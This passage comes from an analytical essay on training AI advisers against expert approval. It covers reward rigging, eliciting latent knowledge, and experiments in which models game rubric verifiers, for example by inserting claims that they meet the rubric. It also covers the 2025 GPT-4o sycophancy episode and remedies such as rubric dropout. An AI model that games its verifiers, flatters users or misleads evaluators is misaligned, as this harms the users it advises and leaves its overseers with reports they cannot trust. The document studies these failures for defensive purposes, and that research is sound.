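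Defenders of judgment-dependence don't have to accept that benefit rose to 87.5%. They can say that only the verdicts of the judges as they are now, of unmanipulated judges, or of idealised judges count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluations should count when an AI system can change those evaluations, and three resemble these replies. Their model concerns people's evaluations of what a system does for them, but the same problems arise for a panel.

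A rigid standard is fixed to the present judges, so the psychologists' new verdicts don't count if a year of drafts turns them against critical friends. But in the worked example the psychologists may not have changed. If they would approve the persuasive bad drafts today, those drafts are beneficial by today's standard, and benefit still rises to 87.5%. Fixing the standard therefore blocks only one of the three routes, and it also preserves any faults the judges have now. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them when the developer recorded his preferences, even though he would have come to question them.

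The second reply is to count only what the judges would have thought without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues' version uses the evaluations people would have come to hold if the system had done nothing. This lets a later panel learn from experience, but even a panel that nobody has influenced can misjudge a draft, because a persuasive draft may exploit only weaknesses the psychologists already had.

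A defender could answer that such a draft manipulates the psychologists as soon as they read it. That seems right if it contains invented evidence. But the new version of "End the friendship" gained their approval partly because it said that some criticisms may be fair, and an honest adviser might say the same. The obvious distinction is that a manipulative draft wins approval for some reason other than the quality of its advice. This assumes that advice can be good or bad regardless of what the judges think, which the defender denies.

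An expert-approval standard works better if benefit depends on what perfect judges would approve. Perfect judges would not be misled by the persuasive drafts, so on this version benefit stayed at 50%. The 875 actual approvals are then only evidence of what perfect judges would say, and poor evidence after training. The example is therefore a serious objection only to the view that actual verdicts create benefit.

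Someone also has to specify what the idealised judges are like. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to any standard that treats one set of evaluations as correct, and it also applies to an objective list. They find that all eight options they consider either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious. One cautious option allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. In Bob's case, this means always doing nothing. They suspect there may be no definitive answer about what is best when preferences change. Still, people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, and Carroll and colleagues hope AI systems could make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

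### Feedback as evidence about a goal

Some researchers have tried to build the evidential view into the system itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as an observation about the intended goal and not as its definition. In their example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it. A more cautious robot would consider which goals might have led her to write that reward for the places she had in mind:

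P(goal | reward, test sites) ∝ P(reward | goal, test sites) × P(goal)

The same reasoning applies to the psychologists' list of four goods. Suppose the developer tested the list only on users whose friends were tactless but kind, and the system now meets a user whose friend steals from her. A developer who cared about protecting people from theft and one who didn't could both have written this list, because theft never came up in the test cases. If the system assigned equal probability to these two kinds of developer beforehand, it should still do so after seeing the list. It can then avoid advice that would be terrible if protection from theft mattered, or ask the developer. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that combined this kind of inference with cautious planning avoided lava that the written reward didn't penalise.

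Assistance games apply a similar idea to what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines them as games in which a human and a robot take turns acting to achieve the human's goal, which only the human knows. The robot assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities after every human action. In one example, the human wants to build one of two shapes out of blocks, and where she puts a block is evidence about which shape she wants. The robot also has to consider her whole strategy, because she might put a block somewhere different if she is giving a hint than if she is only building.

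If the robot grabbed the human's hand and made her place a block, it would learn nothing about which shape she wanted. Similarly, a system that treated approval as evidence would have no reason to trick the psychologists into approving, provided it modelled the effect of the trick correctly, which is a demanding condition. Lang and colleagues note that training on human ratings can be seen as a special case of an assistance problem. Such training goes wrong in their examples because it assumes the raters saw everything.

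The goal can be hard to learn even without deception. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games where the assistant sees the reward for what it and the human did, but never the human's preference, so it can't work out what a different action would have earned. The paper gives learning algorithms but also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in what it calls the adaptive setting.

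Assistance games also assume that the human knows the goal, which fits the user's taste in ice cream better than the psychologists' view of her friendship. The psychologists presumably want what is good for her, but they can be wrong about what that is. The system could instead treat their verdicts as evidence of what benefits her and estimate their error rates, as Dawid and Skene's method does. But the error rates change as the system's answers change. A developer who kept assuming that the panel approved only 20% of unhelpful answers would think 82% of the approved answers were beneficial when the true figure was 51%.

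### Rigging and influencing

A system that acts while it is still learning its goal may be able to affect which goal it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The child would earn a reward of 10 with the goal of becoming a banker, but only 1 with the goal of becoming a doctor. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say:

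| What the parents would say | What the child can do | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Find out by asking either one | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other | Perhaps change the answer by asking the other parent, but not make "banker" more likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
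| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Choose the career by choosing the parent | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions don't affect, so that the agent can only discover it. It is unriggable if the agent can't change the goal on average. More exactly, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the agent might learn after a history *h* of actions and observations, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

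Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π that the agent could follow. Otherwise it is riggable.

With a riggable process, an agent may accept a sure loss to get an easier goal. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. An agent may also avoid learning. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would say "doctor", so the agent asks neither of them and goes straight for the banker's money. Without asking, it gives the banker's goal a 50% chance of being right and expects a reward of 4.9. It earns −0.1 by the doctor's goal, which either parent would have given it.

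Even an unriggable process can let an agent swap its goal for an easier one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal and aim for its opponent to win. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it should help, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

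An assistant that could choose which psychologist to consult might be able to rig its goal in the same way as the child. To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues suggest using a goal that the agent can't affect. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if it were told to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written had nobody turned it on.

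In an uninfluenceable process, the system learns its goal much as people learn facts, but the goal can still be bad. Both parents might recommend a career that would make the child miserable, and the note in the envelope might be foolish. The process is also compatible with the constitution version, since the verdicts of a panel the system can't influence are facts about the world too. If that panel would approve persuasive bad advice, the system can still learn to write it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a developer who wants to correct the goal later may have to accept some risk of rigging.

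### Reporting the truth or predicting the panel

A developer might instead ask the system directly whether its advice would benefit the user. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, where people judge its plans by what the camera would show. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system has to represent what would really happen, so it seems to know about the tampering. The problem is how to train it to report what it knows.

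Christiano and colleagues contrast two ways a system might learn to answer questions. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the vault in terms people understand. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video. If the people supplying the training answers are always right, the two give identical answers in training, so nothing in those answers favours the translator. They differ later, when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there. If people make mistakes in training, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

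Before training, the panel in the worked example was right about 90% of the beneficial answers and 80% of the rest. A reporter that was always right about benefit would therefore agree with the panel only 85% of the time. A reporter that predicted the panel's verdicts could agree nearly 100% of the time if the panel's mistakes were predictable, so training on agreement would favour it. On the constitution version, predicting the panel would be the same as reporting what is good for the user.

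Christiano and colleagues consider several solutions and find a possible failure for each. For example, the person operating the vault could try to fool onlookers and then supply the correct answers, which the operator would know from having planned the trick. This would expose a reporter that copied the onlookers' beliefs, but not one that inferred everything a person could in principle infer from the video. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that depended on physics no human understands. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, discusses rewarding reporters for giving more varied answers. But a human simulator could vary its answers at random, within what a person would find believable.

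Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned the problem into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most probable. Their "evaluation simulator" gives whatever answer the evaluator believes to be true. They prove two results:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the system can learn how those mistakes come about, then every system that performs optimally in all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
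2. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that it doesn't favour one equally capable system over another.

The first result applies most directly to the psychologists, whose mistakes probably follow patterns such as favouring professional vocabulary. The second shows that training might go wrong but not how likely that is, so it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It also concerns only training based on a system's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues further assume that the developer and the system understand the question in the same way, which is easier to believe when the question is whether a diamond is in a room than when it is whether a friendship is good for someone.

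Another approach is to tell the system how unreliable its evaluators are. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, had a model check users' answers to simple addition problems, and often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong ones. Each training example came with a label stating how easily the evaluator was swayed. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. On average, it accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

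In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted writing that they had labelled by its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The original model, which had never seen the slanted writing, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. Harris and colleagues could label the flaws accurately because they had introduced them. A developer who doesn't know that all three psychologists learned the same mistaken theory can't label that flaw.

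### What calling the standard objective achieves

Training an AI system only on expert verdicts can do a lot of good if most of the answers that win approval are beneficial and beneficial answers are easy enough to learn. The practical version of the argument, that such a system ends up pursuing approval instead of benefit, is therefore too strong as a general prediction. But it is right that the optimiser responds to approval rather than to benefit itself. Two developers might hire the same psychologists and use the same scores, though one believes that friendship is good for people whatever anyone thinks and the other believes that the psychologists' approval makes it good. If they train in the same way, they will get the same model, because their beliefs about welfare never enter the calculation. Calling the standard objective therefore doesn't stop the training from rewarding answers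 that experts approve of but that don't benefit people.

A welfare standard can still be objective even if an AI system wins expert approval without improving welfare. Similarly, a room still has a temperature when a lamp beside the thermostat's sensor keeps the sensor at 20 degrees and the room gets cold because the thermostat responds only to the sensor.

When approval reaches 87.5%, the developer who thinks approval creates benefit has no reason to check anything else. The other developer can ask whether users are better off, and can call the training a failure if they aren't. To find out, she needs evidence that the training didn't use, such as how approved advice turned out for a sample of users. In a follow-up of 100 cases, she would expect about 82 to have gone well if the panel's approval were still as good a sign of benefit as it was before training, and about 51 if it had become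 a weaker sign, as in the worked example. Even if her follow-up judged only 80% of cases correctly, she would expect to count about 69 successes in the first scenario and 51 in the second.

The developer may then be tempted to train the system on the follow-ups too, as Anderson and colleagues would like to do with users' later regrets. But users would then become the system's new judges, and an assistant can influence its users directly. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant is trained to increase her later satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. Similarly, an assistant could learn to help people stop missing the friends it had advised them to drop, and hardly any of them would report regret. The developer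 would do better to keep some of the follow-ups out of training and to ask about more than regret, such as whether users still have anyone who would tell them that they drink too much.

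## What happened when models were trained against expert-style criteria?

In the worked example, a panel's approval rose to 87.5% while the share of beneficial answers stayed at 50%. Experiments with real models have produced a milder version of this result. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy detailed rubrics for medical and scientific questions, then checked its answers with judges not used in training.

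### Rubrics in the style of experts

Each question had its own rubric. The reward was the usual weighted sum, adapted to allow for penalties and divided by the total weight:

R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) ÷ Σ |w|

where *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The sum Σ₊ covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things an answer should do, and Σ₋ covers criteria with negative weights, which describe things it shouldn't. Suppose a rubric for the critical friend gives a weight of 3 to suggesting that the user work out which criticisms are accurate, 2 to suggesting that she tell the friend which ones hurt, and −1 to assuring her that the friend is just jealous. An answer that does only the first of these earns (3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The rubrics in the experiment had no negative weights, so they could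 discourage a fault only by rewarding answers that avoided it.

Language models, not doctors or scientists, wrote these rubrics, which come from a collection of about 110,000 in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Several models drafted criteria from a question and a sample answer. A model then merged the drafts and added harder criteria by looking for what made two very good answers stand out. The medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each.

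The resulting rubric can look like an expert's checklist but lack an expert's sense of proportion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, an injury in which a bone at the elbow slips out of place. To meet all 16 criteria, an answer must contain the exact phrase "ligament laxity", have a section titled "Upper Age Limit", use each of two technical names for the injury at least twice, and be brief. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model trains against detailed criteria, but not how well criteria written by experts would have held up.

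### A verifier that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model separately with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had chosen these by comparing several candidates with a reference panel of three more capable models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong verifier on 92% of each. A developer might still choose the weak one because it is much cheaper to run.

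Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the verifier had just begun to give credit, and asked whether the panel would have given it too. Their exploitation rate is

Σ w·N·J ÷ Σ w·N

where *N* is 1 if the verifier credits a criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. These were the results:

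| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Two larger models, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

The rise doesn't by itself prove that the model was learning to exploit the verifier. The rate covers only new credits, and an error-prone verifier will give some of those by chance. Once a model stops improving, these chance credits make up a growing share of the new ones, even if the model has learned no new ways to exploit the verifier.

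The scores are better evidence. In medicine, the weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end of training. The panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Training with a weak verifier was therefore helpful at first and then slightly harmful, but most of the improvement lasted.

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 mistaken credits, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses by type. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole. For example, a criterion might require an answer to tell the user to identify the accurate criticisms and talk to her friend, and the verifier would credit an answer that mentioned only the talk. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a different point on the same topic. The strong verifier made about a seventh as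 many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

A model can also earn credit for answers that merely claim to meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers that another model had written with access to the rubric, then rewarded it for meeting the rubrics. One of its answers to a physics problem included claims that it was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric's criteria, and the verifier gave it a perfect score. By step 600, a search for such language flagged 75% of the model's answers. When the researchers told the same verifier to ignore these claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

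Wang and colleagues largely avoided this by preparing a second model differently. It wrote its own answers instead of copying finished ones, and a teacher with access to the rubric guided its choice of each word. After the same kind of reward training, the search flagged only 1.7% of the model's answers, and its score hardly changed under the stricter instructions. How much a model exploits a verifier therefore depends partly on what it learned before the rewards began.

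### What the physicians contributed

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics that set out what a good answer should contain. The test used 1,000 of the conversations, and another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers against the rubrics rather than the physicians doing so.

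With the weak verifier, the model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-verifier model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19%. The decline still matters because it appears under criteria that the training never used.

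The researchers also compared the panel with human experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as passed or failed for answers by older models. They measured agreement with an F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier scored 80 in both fields, and the weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the strong verifier it was checking did, and it may have been wrong about some of the 15–21% of new credits it rejected. The evidence against the weak verifier is stronger because it comes from the experts, the panel and HealthBench.

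### A rubric that leaves something out

Even a perfect verifier can apply only the criteria it has. If the psychologists list twenty things that good advice about friendship should mention but nothing it should avoid, an assistant could cover all twenty at great length and invent some of the details, and the verifier would correctly give it full marks.

To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one they had trained under the strong verifier. The three panel models judged both models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubrics and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, and the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

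The paper's breakdown of the results gives slightly different figures, 86.3% and 82.2%, for the 432 questions on which neither way of judging produced a tie. On 304 of those questions, the judges favoured the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't. Whichever figures are right, most verdicts were reversed.

Without the rubrics, the judges gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

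| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model met 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, but met slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding things than before. Its largest gain, from 26% to 60%, was on safety disclaimers, which the three psychiatrists had agreed about least.

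The longer answers contained more false claims, but meeting more of the criteria for what to include was almost uncorrelated with the *proportion* of claims that were false. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, though a patient who acts on a false one could still be harmed.

The judges who worked without rubrics weren't neutral either. They had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. These instructions are sensible, but they favour the original model and work much like a short rubric. So the experiment shows that two sets of criteria conflict, and someone still has to judge which is closer to what benefits a patient. The answer is fairly easy for accuracy, since false medical advice threatens both health and knowledge, which are on most objective lists.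 It is less clear for conciseness, because some patients want a long answer.

The conflict was weaker on HealthBench. Leaving out ties, the trained model scored higher on the physicians' rubrics in 68% of conversations, while judges without rubrics preferred the original in 57%. The trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The physicians had given 22.5% of the weight to things a response should avoid, which may explain part of the difference. But the model was trained on RubricHub's criteria, not the physicians', and training on theirs might have exposed gaps in them too.

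Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with their generated rubrics and report that it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2. This shows that a small model can learn to cover much of what physicians ask for, but not that physicians would prefer its answers to GPT-5's, much less that patients would be healthier for following them.

Nobody in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment followed the advice, so it could not affect anyone's welfare. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, and they acknowledge that their judges may share blind spots with the verifiers. Their results are good evidence that a rubric score can rise while answers get worse by other reasonable standards, but they are not good evidence of how much the answers would have helped or harmed anyone.

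### People as judges

Human judges have the same kind of weakness. In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, training models on imperfect rewards led people to accept many more wrong answers. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. People also accepted wrong answers much less often than after training on imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than training in general, had taught the models to mislead.

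On the reading questions, people often marked the correct-answer model's work as "unsure" because the model had learned to find the right answer but not to explain it convincingly. On the programming tasks, people became more confident and better at telling correct work from incorrect work. Later work with rubrics has found a similar gap between reward and quality when the judges are language models. But Wen and colleagues' solution depends on an answer key, and there isn't one for the critical friend.

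A few months later, the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

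Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, and it has since described the release as "the wrong call".

The testers' unease was valuable largely because it was a separate source of evidence. Thumbs-up ratings had already helped shape the model, so when OpenAI looked at such ratings again in its user test, it was partly repeating the measurement it had trained on. The episode is not enough to conclude that the experts knew what was good for people and the users didn't. The testers were OpenAI's own model designers, not psychologists. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about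 the model's tone and style.

The case also shows that a final verdict can be wrong, since OpenAI concluded within days that it had misread the evidence. But it based this conclusion on the model's behaviour and the company's own written standards, and it doesn't report what happened to the people who took the model's advice.

### Judges that are harder to fool

Most remedies researchers have tested make mistaken approval less likely, but they don't give the judge any new information about the people who will use the answers.

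The simplest remedy is a stronger verifier. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, it cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The benefit was large, but the strong verifier read the same answers and applied the same rubrics as the weak one. It wouldn't check whether the user had any other friends if the psychologists' rubric left that out.

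A developer can also stop training before the decline begins. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when to stop without consulting the panel. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods get closer as the model learns what the rubrics reward. Under the weak verifier, they stopped converging at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the verifier's own score did not indicate the coming decline.

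The same test showed that the original medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it saw the rubric first, about twice the best score from training with the weak verifier without seeing the rubric. Much of what the model lacked was knowledge of the rubric's criteria. The stopping rule can show when a model will learn no more about the criteria, but not whether they are the right ones.

Yang, Guo and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, a method that hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion is no longer rewarded every time. Shan and Shao similarly describe rubric exploitation as overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to one version of a standard.

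Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade their answers to new questions. For the largest model, the stronger judge's scores late in training were:

| | No dropout | About half the criteria hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The medical questions came from a difficult part of HealthBench, so their scores reflect physicians' criteria. Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have gained little from it. Each result but one comes from a single training run.

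Dropout works less well when multiple criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding them together raised the stronger judge's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But hiding criteria can't make up for ones missing from the rubric.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the missing criteria before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps:

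1. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric.
2. Another model confirms that the answer really has a serious defect.
3. A third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks.
4. A fourth checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the criteria that were already sound.

In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the method adds a criterion about location.

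The researchers tested the revised rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that corrected for length or style, so longer answers don't explain the improvement.

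Unlike a stronger verifier, RubricArmor can add a consideration that the rubric lacked, but only if a language model detects the defect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the model that confirms defects can pass into the rubric. If that model made the same mistake as some physicians about pain after a spinal injury, it would not flag the advice "no anaesthetic needed", and the rubric would not be revised.

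### Evidence from outside the training

Judges that take no part in training provide new evidence, at least about the quality of the answers. Without the reference panel, HealthBench and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers would have seen only rising rewards. Such a judge adds more when its mistakes differ from the verifier's. The judge that Wang and colleagues call independent was GPT-4o-mini, the model Mahmoud and colleagues had chosen as their weak verifier. Wang and colleagues did make it stricter by requiring it to quote the text that earned each credit.

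A separate judge can also become a less reliable check if a developer uses it to choose between models. If she trains fifty versions of an assistant and releases the one the judge rates highest, she has selected for that judge's mistakes as well as for good advice. Psychologists who had never seen the rubrics might be better separate judges than another language model, because their mistakes are less likely to match the verifier's, but they would still be judging the advice before anyone had followed it.

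The delayed outcomes that Anderson and colleagues propose, such as users' later regrets, would provide a different kind of evidence because they would come from users' lives. Developers could follow up with willing users by asking about a particular decision or using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would first use the answers to evaluate their systems, and would train on the answers only after validating them.

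Anderson and colleagues haven't tested this, and they expect it to be difficult. Few people may reply, their replies may be biased, and collecting them could turn into surveillance. They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
2. Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user.
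3. Compare whole conversations by what users later report.

Only the last uses later outcomes directly. The other two use predictions, and a system could learn to exploit a predictor much as it exploits a verifier. For example, an assistant might learn to sound comfortable with uncertainty without helping the user tolerate it.

Such follow-ups can reveal effects that psychologists couldn't discover by scoring the AI's answers, however carefully. Anderson and colleagues cite two studies that provide some evidence of this. A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that their well-being didn't improve. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI made people less willing to help others and more dependent on the system.

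Follow-ups also need a comparison. If the user talks to her friend and is content a year later, she might have been just as content without the advice. A developer could randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant and compare how the groups fare. Suppose after a year the first group has kept more friends and the second is sleeping better. Someone would then have to weigh the friendships against the sleep to judge which group was better off, and could do so knowing how much of each the users actually had.
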